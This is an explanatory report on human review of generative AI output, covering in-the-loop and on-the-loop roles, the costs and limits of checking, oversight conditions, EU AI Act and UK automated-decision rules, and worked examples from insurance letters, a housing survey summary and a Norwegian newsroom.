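# Human Oversight of Generative AI Outputs and What It Costs

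## What it means to have people check AI output

Generative AI systems produce text, computer code, images and other material from instructions. Businesses, hospitals and public bodies use them to draft letters, summarise records, answer customers and write software. The systems make mistakes, sometimes serious ones, so organisations that rely on them usually promise that a person checks the results. Human oversight is the general name for the arrangements meant to keep this promise, in which people monitor, check, correct, override or stop an AI system. A reviewer is the person who examines an output, whatever their job title. An escaped error is a fault that gets past the reviewer and reaches someone who relies on the output.

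Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. Somebody has to assign the role, train the person who fills it and give that person a place in the organisation. The work consists of monitoring and intervening, and intervening requires both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to change it. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Approvals alone cannot show this, because a reviewer who approves everything may be checking a reliable system carefully or not checking a poor one at all.

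### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop must act on an output, usually by approving it, before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors a system that proceeds unless that person steps in. For example, an insurer might use an AI system to draft replies to customers. A claims handler who must press "send" on every draft is in the loop. If the replies go out automatically while the handler watches and can stop them, the handler is on the loop.

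Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The process can produce nothing without the gate, but it can run without the switch, which is there to redirect it. They place the boundary between levels 5 and 6 of an older scale of automation that runs from manual control to full autonomy. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. On the scale, this is one more increment, but for Baum and Laux the person's role has changed in kind. If an insurer's claims handler is ill, for example, letters that need approval pile up, while letters with a ten-minute veto window all go out unread.

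Some writers add a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving each decision gives the strongest control of the three positions but is also the slowest, and it becomes rubber-stamping when volume rises. Review from over the loop can handle the volume but detects harm to individuals late. The same work recommends combining the positions according to the stakes, with individual approval for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people. Nearly everyone interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described the human in the loop as today's default, and many expected a move to the human on the loop as confidence in the systems grows.

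Researchers define "human oversight" differently. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) treat the human in the loop as one common form of it. Baum and Laux reserve the term for someone outside the process who is prepared, and in a position, to correct it. The broader definition suits a study of costs better, since an hour of checking costs the same under either definition. But the stricter one is a useful reminder that a person who must click "approve" on every output, and does so without judgment, is in the loop but oversees nothing. What makes an approval a real check is partly a legal question.

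### Three traditions

The vocabulary is older than generative AI. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and the word "loop" meant something different in each.

In aviation, being "in the loop" meant being part of a control circuit that ran from instruments to pilot to controls and back. In *Automation, Supervisory Control and Workload In Flight Management*, a summary of five years of cockpit research for NASA, Sheridan (1983) wrote that the pilot was changing from a "continuous in-the-loop controller" into a "flight manager" who programs and monitors automatic systems. An office worker who approves AI drafts today looks more like the flight manager than the original human in the loop, who operated the controls directly. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, used the term "supervisory control" for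 the manager's job of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically.

Researchers soon learned that such supervision is hard work. In one experiment that Sheridan describes, people juggled competing tasks on a computer display. They rated their mental workload higher as the load increased, but only while they could keep up. Once they fell behind, their ratings dropped, as though they cared less the further behind they got. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, argued that because pilots in command are responsible for the flight, they must be involved in it, and that they need information to stay involved. They must also be able to monitor the automation, so it has to behave predictably.

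Pilots can supervise cockpit automation in two ways. Under "management by consent", the automation waits for the pilot's explicit agreement, and under "management by exception", it may act on its own. *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences* reports a survey of 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred consent, mostly because it left them in control. They leaned towards exception when time was short, workload was high and the task was less critical. Office workers face much the same pressures when they decide how closely to check AI output.

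Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into three groups according to the human role in authorising force. Some select targets and fire only on a human command (in the loop), some do so under an operator who can override them (on the loop), and some need no human at all (out of the loop). The organisation counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively absent.

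The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) makes a similar distinction. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, while an operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets but lets the operator stop the engagement. Both must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that the department left this phrase unchanged when it revised its policy. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some operator-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, where approval for each shot could easily come too late.

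In machine learning, the human in the loop teaches the model. Baum and Laux give the example of active learning, in which a system repeatedly asks a person to label the examples it is least certain about. People also score chatbots' answers during training, and developers use the scores to improve later answers. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, grant that this learning contains a real loop, because human feedback returns to the machine and changes it. But nobody designed it as oversight, and a label can improve a later model without stopping the current one's bad answers from reaching customers.

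Everyday use of "human in the loop" mixes several roles. The news site Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, found business leaders applying the phrase to people who type instructions, people who take over at sensitive moments such as payment, and people who review finished work. Wilson and colleagues think the metaphor does harm. Keeping a friend "in the loop" means passing on information without expecting the friend to act, while a control loop exists to change what happens. A company that copies a manager into every AI-written email can truthfully say that a human is in the loop, but only in the first sense. Wilson and colleagues call such talk "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

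### Where a check can sit

It is more informative to ask where in the life of an output a person can act. There are five main points.

| Point of the check | What a person does | What it can prevent | What it can only repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions before generation | Sets the task, the sources and the limits | Whole classes of fault, such as replies on forbidden subjects | Nothing in an existing output; better instructions help the next one |
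| Approval before release | Accepts, edits or rejects each output | Any fault the reviewer notices | Nothing; faults the reviewer misses are left to later checks |
| Sampled review | Examines a selection to estimate the quality of all | Faults in the selection, if review comes before release | The process that produced the faults outside the selection |
| Monitoring after release | Watches outputs, error rates and unusual patterns | Further harm from a fault, and its repetition | Outputs that people have already used |
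| Complaint or appeal | Reopens a case when someone objects | The same fault in later cases | The case itself, after the harm has begun |

Baum and Laux draw the line between preventing and repairing at the moment an output takes effect, regardless of how long the check takes. If a company holds a day's letters overnight and releases them after a morning review, the reviewer can still stop a bad one. A reviewer who reads the same letters an hour after they went out can correct the system's settings or send an apology.

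Instructions differ from the other checks because people give them before the system produces anything to read. Baum and Laux use the example of a self-driving car that brakes in an emergency, too fast for any passenger to approve or veto. A person can still set in advance how sensitive the brakes should be. Likewise, the insurer can instruct its system not to quote settlement figures. That removes one kind of error from every letter at almost no cost per letter, but it doesn't prevent errors that nobody foresaw.

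Reviewing a small sample of outputs can show how often a system fails, but it misses most of the individual faults. Suppose the insurer sends 10,000 letters a month and 200 of them, or 2%, contain a serious fault. A reviewer who reads 500 letters at random and misses nothing in them will find about ten of the faulty ones. That is enough to estimate the error rate fairly well, and perhaps to diagnose the problem, but the other 190 or so faulty letters still reach customers. If each individual letter matters, the organisation needs some other check.

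Checks after release can find problems that an individual reviewer cannot. For example, someone reading a single letter may be unable to see a slight bias in tone or in the treatment of one group of customers that is obvious across a thousand letters. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's AI-written report, from systemic oversight, where a designer looks across many cases and retrains a system whose performance has drifted. They add compliance oversight, such as a hospital officer using patients' reports to order retraining. Complaints can reveal faults that every internal check missed, but only if the person affected notices the fault, knows where to object and thinks it worth the trouble, so a customer who receives a wrong but plausible refusal may never write back.

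### Why generated output is hard to check

Older AI systems mostly produced a score, such as a borrower's 4% risk of default, or a yes/no prediction, such as whether a transaction was fraudulent. Checking these was never easy, as Mitchell and colleagues note, because the more accurate methods were often harder to explain. But the reviewer only had to judge whether a single output was correct, and for many predictions this eventually becomes clear, for example when the borrower repays or defaults.

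A generated report may contain a hundred statements, each of which can be wrong separately, and the reviewer's work grows with every page. Often there is no single right answer either. Two good summaries of the same meeting will differ in wording, order and selection, so a reviewer cannot lay the output beside a model answer and look for differences. The reviewer has to judge whether this version is good enough for its purpose, and competent people will sometimes disagree. (AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with tools, add the steps they took to the pile.)

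Fluent writing makes errors harder to catch. In human work, clumsy prose and missing references are often signs that the writer didn't know the subject well, and experienced readers learn to slow down when they see them. But a language model can write an invented claim as smoothly as a true one. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as evidence of accuracy. They also report that experienced programmers assumed code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which are small automatic tests of individual parts and cover only what somebody thought to test. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite conflicting evidence, also makes people more likely to miss errors.

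Omissions are even harder to catch, because the reviewer has no wrong text to notice. For example, code might lack a check that a user has permission to open a file. The program still runs, and every line in it may be correct.

An invented example shows how different these faults are. A housing manager asks an AI system to summarise a surveyor's 14-page report on a block of flats. The surveyor considers the building sound overall, mentions cracked plaster in the stairwell, and gives the roof about ten more years. On the fourth floor a balcony railing has come loose at two fixings, and the surveyor advises closing the balcony until a contractor has repaired it. Page 12 records that the surveyor found the basement plant room locked and could not inspect the boilers or the main electrical panel. The manager receives this summary:

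> The building is sound overall. The main issue is cracked plaster in the stairwell, which will cost about £8,000 to repair. The roof has about ten years left, and the fourth-floor balcony railing is somewhat loose.

The £8,000 is an invented fact, because the surveyor gave no costs. A careful clerk who knows nothing about buildings could find the error by checking each claim against the original report.

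Catching the distorted emphasis takes judgment. The summary is right that the plaster is cracked and the railing is loose, so a reviewer who checks statements one by one may pass both. To see the fault, the reviewer must read the surveyor's advice about the balcony and understand that a possible fall from the fourth floor matters more than plaster. It also helps to know that the manager will use the summary partly to decide what to repair first.

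The summary doesn't mention the locked plant room, so nothing in it directs the reviewer to page 12. Someone who has read many surveys might wonder why the summary doesn't cover heating and electrics, and go looking. Anyone else would have to read the whole report to find the omission.

The more thorough the check, the less time the AI system saves. Suppose the manager would need 45 minutes to do the work by hand, with 30 for reading the report and 15 for writing the summary. The AI system drafts a summary in seconds. Looking up each of its claims takes ten minutes, which still saves 35, and will probably expose the £8,000 fault and perhaps the one about the railing. Reading the full report and comparing it with the summary takes 35 minutes and gives the reviewer a fair chance of finding all three faults, but saves only ten minutes, before any corrections. A manager who skips the check saves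 all 45 minutes but leaves the balcony open.

The numbers differ for real tasks, and for some, checking the output takes a small fraction of the time that doing the work would have taken. The general question is how much time people save by using AI, and how much of that they then spend making its output safe to use.

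## What a meaningful human check requires

A person can approve an output without being able to judge it, so researchers and lawmakers have tried to define when a human check is meaningful.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this reliably only under four conditions. The person needs causal power, meaning the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. They need epistemic access, or enough knowledge of the situation to see when and how to act. They need self-control, so that they can choose an action and carry it out. They also need fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to the interests of everyone involved.

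The list leaves out competence because being competent at a task means knowing what to do and being able to do it, and the other conditions already cover both. Training and expertise help a reviewer meet those conditions but don't guarantee it. At the end of a ten-hour shift, a claims handler with twenty years' experience may miss an error that a rested newcomer with the right file open would catch.

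### A reviewer with a button and little else

Suppose an insurer gives a claims handler 40 seconds for each letter that its AI system drafts. The screen shows the draft and buttons to approve or override it, but not the customer's policy or claim. In one draft, the system rejects a claim for a burst pipe on the grounds that the policy excludes water damage. But the policy excludes only slow leaks, and the insurer owes the money.

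Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only appear to make a difference, as when a stop button is broken or a workplace ignores what the reviewer does. The handler seems to have causal power, since pressing "override" stops the letter. That power is real if a colleague rewrites each rejected letter, but the button is a pseudo-option if the system passes the same draft to other handlers until one approves it.

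This check fails outright on epistemic access. The refusal letter is fluent and plausible, and the handler cannot see the document that contains the evidence against it. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to do the job, but the handler has nothing to compare the letter with.

A handler may have enough self-control for the first letter of the day, but at 90 letters an hour, they will have read about 600 by the end of a seven-hour shift. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. They count this as a lack of self-control even though the person has done nothing wrong. The remedy is to improve the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) also links self-control to stimulating work and to the reviewer's autonomy.

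The handler presumably wants customers to get the right answer, but also has to meet the target of 90 letters an hour. Such role conflicts can weaken a reviewer's intention to correct errors, and so can paperwork. Having to justify their conduct may make reviewers more attentive, but if the insurer demands a written report for each override, a handler who merely suspects an error may let the letter go out unchanged.

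The missing documents are the most serious problem, because without them even a rested, well-meaning handler couldn't find the error. Once the handler has them, the main constraint is time. If reading the policy and the claim takes four minutes per letter, checking 10,000 letters a month takes about 670 hours instead of 110. The override button costs the insurer almost nothing by comparison.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible for an outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. On this account, the handler is not responsible for the wrongful refusal, but the managers who set the 40 seconds and withheld the file may well be. People in the handler's position seem to feel similarly. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseeing drones in which participants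 who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally linked to the crash than those who had one.

The four conditions are more useful for identifying a bad check than for confirming a good one. Sterz and colleagues require "sufficient" knowledge and power without saying how much that is. They reasonably defend this vagueness by arguing that a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of supervision. But an insurer can't use the definition to determine whether four minutes per letter is enough.

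### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, divides the work of oversight between an AI system's provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. A company that builds a system for its own use is both provider and deployer.

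Article 14 is mainly about the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Some of the necessary measures belong in the system itself, and the provider may leave others for the deployer to put in place. Between them, the measures must enable the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

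- understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must also confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

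Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk.

Sterz and colleagues compared an almost final text of the Act with their four conditions and found most of them in it. The ability to override or stop the system gives the overseer causal power, and the duties about understanding and interpretation provide epistemic access. The Act has little that corresponds directly to fitting intentions, because the law regulates conduct, though large fines give companies a reason to comply. Sterz and colleagues criticize the drafting for being less concrete in some places than in others. The Act specifies a stop button, for example, but also requires a proper understanding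 of the system's limits, which could mean almost anything. They also note that Article 14's list mentions the system's output but never its input, although an overseer may need to understand both.

That omission matters a great deal for generated text, because the input is often the source document. A provider could supply clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a working override, and the deployer could still hide the source from reviewers and allow them only 40 seconds per output. The deployer would have to argue that it had given its reviewers the "necessary support". Neither article sets a minimum time or expressly requires access to the sources, so the outcome would depend on technical standards and, eventually, the courts.

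No court will decide such a case soon, because EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start applying in August 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed sensitive areas, such as employment, education and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and toys.

Most everyday uses of generative AI will remain outside these rules even then, because the classification depends on what an organisation uses a system for, not on the underlying technology.

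| Use of generative AI | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising and ranking job applications | Yes | The list includes the selection of job candidates |
| Marking students' essays | Yes | The list includes the evaluation of learning outcomes |
| Recommending who should receive a public benefit | Yes | The list includes eligibility for essential public assistance |
| Assessing an applicant's risk for health insurance | Yes | The list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover |
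| Answering customers about home insurance claims | Usually no | The insurance entry doesn't extend to claims correspondence |
| Polishing a report that a caseworker has already written | Usually no | The Act exempts tasks that only improve finished human work, unless the system profiles people |
| Writing marketing copy, minutes or ordinary software | No | None of these uses is on the list |

A general-purpose chatbot can move from one category to the other. If a recruiter uses a chatbot to rank applicants when its developer never intended it for hiring, the recruiter has changed the system's purpose and may take on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's. A small firm could do this unknowingly by pasting CVs into a chat window.

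### When AI-written text needs no label

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required deployers to disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated or AI-manipulated. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, explain what such a review involves. They are unusually specific but not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

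Human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text, and at least checks the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can, in practice, approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds. A spelling or grammar check does not qualify, nor does an automated review, the mere existence of an editorial policy, or a cursory approval by someone who hasn't engaged with the content. In one of the Commission's examples, a website must label its articles because a second AI system reviews and edits them before a human editor glances over the grammar.

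The editor must also sign off after the AI system has made its last substantive change. Otherwise, the exception no longer applies and the publisher must treat the result as AI-generated. This is easy to get wrong. For example, if a newsroom approves an article and software then shortens it for a mobile app, nobody has reviewed the version that most readers see.

Careful review alone does not satisfy the separate condition of editorial responsibility. A person or organisation must bear ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and the European Commission wants their identity and contact details to be easy for the public to find. For example, the company that publishes a newspaper can take this responsibility, as can a research centre for an academic blog that its staff have peer-reviewed.

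The duty covers only published text, meaning text available to a fairly large and indeterminate group of people, so it excludes private correspondence and internal documents. The insurer's letters need no label under this rule, even if its staff check them carelessly. An AI-written report for investors on a listed company's website does need one, unless somebody has properly reviewed it. The same goes for a weather service's AI-written storm warning on social media.

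Suppose a council published an AI summary like the housing manager's to tell residents whether their building was safe. Fact-checking would expose the invented repair cost, but it might miss the played-down balcony and the uninspected boilers. A reviewer who met the requirement for relevant knowledge and professional judgement could catch those two faults, but the minimum in the guidelines is well below the review such a text needs.

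Article 50 doesn't require anyone to review the text. A publisher that finds review too expensive can label the text and publish it unread. The provision is therefore a modest safeguard against errors, but it does prevent a publisher from using a token check as a reason to leave the label off.

### Meaningful involvement in UK law

Under data protection law, whether a human is involved in a decision can affect which rules apply. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects an €825 million fine against Uber with this restriction.

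The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively. They define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

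Parliament left it to others to work out what "meaningful" means in practice. In March 2026 the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on the question. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making), the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
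- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list resembles the conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose, but the ICO adds rules that an inspector could apply. The reviewer should meet the criteria for every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. An insurer that reads 500 of its 10,000 monthly letters might learn a lot about its error rate, but it could not claim meaningful human involvement in the other 9,500.

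The review also has to come before the organisation applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. Designing the system or feeding it data doesn't count as review. The organisation should record how the reviewer took part.

These rules apply only to significant decisions, but the burst-pipe letter could easily be one, because the ICO lists denial of insurance among the effects that organisations should consider. If the AI system decided to refuse the claim and the handler approved the letter without seeing the policy, the handler did not consider the relevant data, and the insurer would have made a solely automated decision. The decision would not be solely automated if the handler had studied the claim, decided to refuse it and then asked the system to write the letter.

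Failing the test doesn't by itself make the decision unlawful. The insurer may often automate such decisions, though the limits are tighter when they rely on sensitive information such as health records. But it must then tell customers about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request, and allow them to contest the result. The risk is that the insurer wrongly believes its handler's involvement exempts it from these rules, and so provides none of these safeguards.

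That mistake may be common. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports that the ICO found many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

One of the ICO's examples shows that the standard is still open to argument. An automatic clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement. But a manager who looks only at the clocking-in data could not discover that the clock was wrong, or that the employee's supervisor had agreed to a later start. Whether the review should count as meaningful depends on what else the manager considered, which the example does not specify.

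The American privacy group EPIC objects more broadly that the guidance deals with an "extremely narrow" area of automated decision-making. A system that strongly steers a human decision can do as much harm as one that decides alone, but these provisions don't cover it if the human's part is meaningful.

The guidance is still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO then listed the final version for winter 2026. On 30 September, the new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions with the same powers (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). On 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), the regulator's report on online advertising, still described the regulator's products on automated decisions as forthcoming. The statutory definition is already in force, but some of the detail in the guidance is likely to change. The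 regulator also plans a statutory code of practice, which the guidance will inform.

### The case against oversight mandates

All these rules assume that a suitable person, in suitable conditions, will improve the result. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that lawmakers have adopted this assumption without evidence. Of the 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents he examined from around the world, 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human input.

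Green argues that none of the three approaches works. An organisation can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who rubber-stamps them. Discretion helps only if people know when to depart from the algorithm, and most of the experiments and field studies he reviews suggest that people accept bad recommendations and override good ones. Policies that call for meaningful oversight rarely define it. The measures they promote, such as explanations of the algorithm's reasoning, often fail to improve people's judgement and can increase their trust in wrong answers.

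Organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it outperforms their staff at some task, and then ask the same staff to correct it. Green believes that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one, so the overseer has a more difficult job than before.

Green's second charge is that mandating human oversight does harm beyond wasting money, because the promise of a human check makes people comfortable with systems they would otherwise reject. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about a risk score called COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness, but it allowed judges to consider the score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green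 finds this reasoning circular, because the score has no purpose unless it changes some sentences, and then it needs to be good enough for that use. He thinks the court should have directly addressed whether it was good enough, and that judicial discretion allowed the court to avoid the question.

Green applies similar reasoning to override rates. Some regulators treat constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the human has no real role, which seems sensible. But if people will trust a system only when officials often overrule it, Green says, the agency should improve the system or stop using it. Officials could also easily meet an override target by rejecting sound outputs.

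The third part of the argument is that human oversight can let leaders present a bad purchasing decision as a failure by their staff. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false match from a facial recognition system. The companies behind the technology and the police chief both blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The investigation was poor, but the chief had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

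Sterz and colleagues' account of responsibility supports Green here. If a reviewer lacked the time, knowledge or power to prevent a mistake, blaming that reviewer is unfair and leaves the cause of the mistake in place. The claims handler could easily be blamed in this way, because after a complaint about the burst pipe, the insurer could truthfully say that a trained employee had approved the letter.

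His evidence applies only partly to generative AI. Most of it concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will offend again, which nobody can check at the time. But reviewers can check for many of the faults in generated text. For example, a handler who has the insurance policy can find out whether it covers burst pipes. Checking a claim against a source may be far easier than writing the text, which is not true of most predictions. Where the output is itself a judgement, such as a recommendation to refuse a benefit or a summary of whether a parent is fit to care for a child, the reviewer faces the same difficulty that Green describes.

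### Making a mandate testable

Sterz and colleagues warn against rejecting all oversight because some of it is done badly. They cite studies in which people caught automated errors. Green also mentions one, in which staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. If some checks work and others don't, a law could require organisations to find out whether theirs work.

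This is close to what Green recommends. He would presume that human oversight fails until the agency that wants to use the algorithm shows otherwise. The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all. Then it would test people and the algorithm together, first with members of the public in a laboratory, because such studies are quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would do the work. It would adopt the system only if people could perform the oversight and decisions improved. Afterwards it would keep monitoring the system, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

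The insurer could run a simple version in a week by giving its handlers 200 draft letters, 20 of them with known serious faults, under the usual conditions of 40 seconds per letter and no file. The share of faulty letters they detect is their catch rate, and the sound letters they wrongly reject are false alarms. If the handlers found four of the 20, their catch rate would be 20%, and the insurer could hardly call them a safeguard. It could then repeat the test with different letters, the policy and claim on screen, and four minutes per letter. A rise to 80% would show the benefit of the extra 560 hours a month. If the rate barely changed, the insurer would need a different kind of check or a better system.

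Current law only partly provides such a test. An inspector can establish whether a reviewer acted before the decision took effect, had the authority to change it and saw the relevant documents. These checks are better than a bare promise of human involvement, but the ICO's criteria and the European Commission's guidelines describe the review process without setting a catch rate. A reviewer could satisfy every item and still miss most of the faults. Article 14 may go further, because it requires oversight to be effective and says its purpose is to prevent or minimise risk. Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to decide what "effective" means. A court could reasonably ask a company for evidence that its reviewers catch errors.

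Testing would answer Green's first objection better than his others, because a high catch rate cannot justify a system that should not exist. Green regards police facial recognition as unjust no matter how accurate it becomes, and he fears that good oversight would make it harder to oppose. He therefore wants the public, or an elected body, to approve an agency's justification for using an algorithm before the agency can use it. He points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it.

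A private insurer has no council to ask, but it could require the executive who sets the 40-second limit to sign the test results. There would then be a record that the executive knew how many faulty letters to expect when one gets through.

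## Who does the checking

In most UK firms that use AI, whoever asked for an output also checks it. The fullest evidence comes from *AI Adoption Research* by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), for which interviewers telephoned 3,500 private businesses with at least five employees in early 2025. Interviewers asked the 700 that used AI, mostly for text, how much human "input or checking" went into its outputs and decisions. Of these, 67% answered "significant", 17% "some", 10% "a little" and 2% none.

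The ICO cites these figures in its impact assessment on automated decisions, but firms probably check less than their answers suggest. Writing a careful instruction counts as input, so a firm whose staff never read the results could still have answered "significant". The interviewers spoke to the person responsible for technology, who may not know which chatbots other staff use. The survey also almost entirely left out public administration, education and health care.

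In follow-up interviews, most firms using AI told DSIT a person always reviewed the outputs. But they usually left this to whoever had used the AI, and only a few had a set procedure, typically a checklist. One large business said its time-saving uses of ChatGPT required no oversight.

*UK marketers fail to check AI outputs, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) reports on the narrower question of how often marketers review AI outputs before using them. Only 27% of 75 senior marketing leaders said they always do, and 12% said they rarely or almost never do. The sample is small, but the two surveys don't contradict each other, because a firm that carefully checks nine outputs out of ten does a significant amount of checking and still misses any fault in the tenth.

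Neither survey shows whether the people who checked outputs did it well. That depends largely on what they knew, what they could do about a fault, and whether anyone had paid for their time.

| Reviewer | What the person usually knows | What the person can do | Who pays for the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user who asked for the output | Its purpose, and sometimes the subject | Edit it, discard it or do the work by hand | The user's employer, out of the time that AI saved |
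| A colleague or editor | The organisation's standards and its readers | Send it back or hold it | The employer, sometimes from another team's budget |
| A specialist, such as a lawyer or doctor | The field, and sometimes the case | Refuse to sign | The client or employer, at a professional's rate |
| A dedicated review team | The rules and the faults that recur | Approve or reject, within the employer's rules | The employer, as a separate item in the budget |
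| An outside contractor | The output and the marking instructions | Score or criticise it | The company that wants the scores, often through an agency |
| The recipient | Their own circumstances | Complain, appeal or ignore it | Usually the recipient |

### A newsroom where the check takes seconds

Bergens Tidende is a regional daily newspaper in western Norway. Its reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day, and the paper does not currently allow AI to write them. But once a reporter has finished a story, an AI system writes a summary of it. The reporter is responsible for checking the summary, and an editor then checks it too.

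In *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026), Jan Stian Vold, the newspaper's development editor, estimates that a reporter who knows the story needs between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to check a summary. The editor's review adds a minute or two. Writing the summary by hand would take the reporter three to five minutes.

On these figures, AI saves the reporter between one and nearly five minutes per story, or between 15 minutes and an hour and 40 minutes a day across the newsroom. In the least favourable case, the reporter's and editor's checks together take four minutes and replace three minutes of writing, so the newsroom loses a minute per story. But an editor would probably want to read a summary written by a reporter too, in which case using AI adds no editing time.

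Vold guessed that about one summary in ten needs a fix, or roughly two a day. The usual faults are clumsy grammar and missing what the reporter thinks is the main point. He said the summaries almost never contain invented facts, and as far as the paper knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way. Even rewriting both faulty summaries from scratch would take reporters only six to ten minutes a day.

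The evidence is thin, since these are one editor's estimates and nobody at the paper has timed the checks. Trattner, a professor at the University of Bergen, discloses that Bergens Tidende and its owner, Schibsted Media, are partners in his research centre and help to fund it. The estimate of one in ten can include only faults that somebody noticed. A reporter who barely glanced at the summaries would also finish in seconds and report few problems, so the paper would have to plant some errors to measure how many its reporters catch.

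Still, the check is probably quick, because the reporter has already interviewed the people, read the documents and decided what matters most. The reporter can spot a wrong figure or misplaced emphasis in the summary from memory, without looking anything up.

Prior knowledge helps reviewers most when they are checking for omissions. The housing manager needed 35 minutes to have a fair chance of finding that the summary had left out the locked plant room. The surveyor would probably have noticed the same omission in under a minute because they had tried the door.

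A reporter at Bergens Tidende can check an AI summary quickly because they have already spent hours on the story, which the newspaper needed them to do anyway. If AI wrote the stories too, the reporter would know much less about each one and would have to check the story before they could properly check the summary. The newspaper would save a great deal of writing time, but reviewing each summary would take longer.

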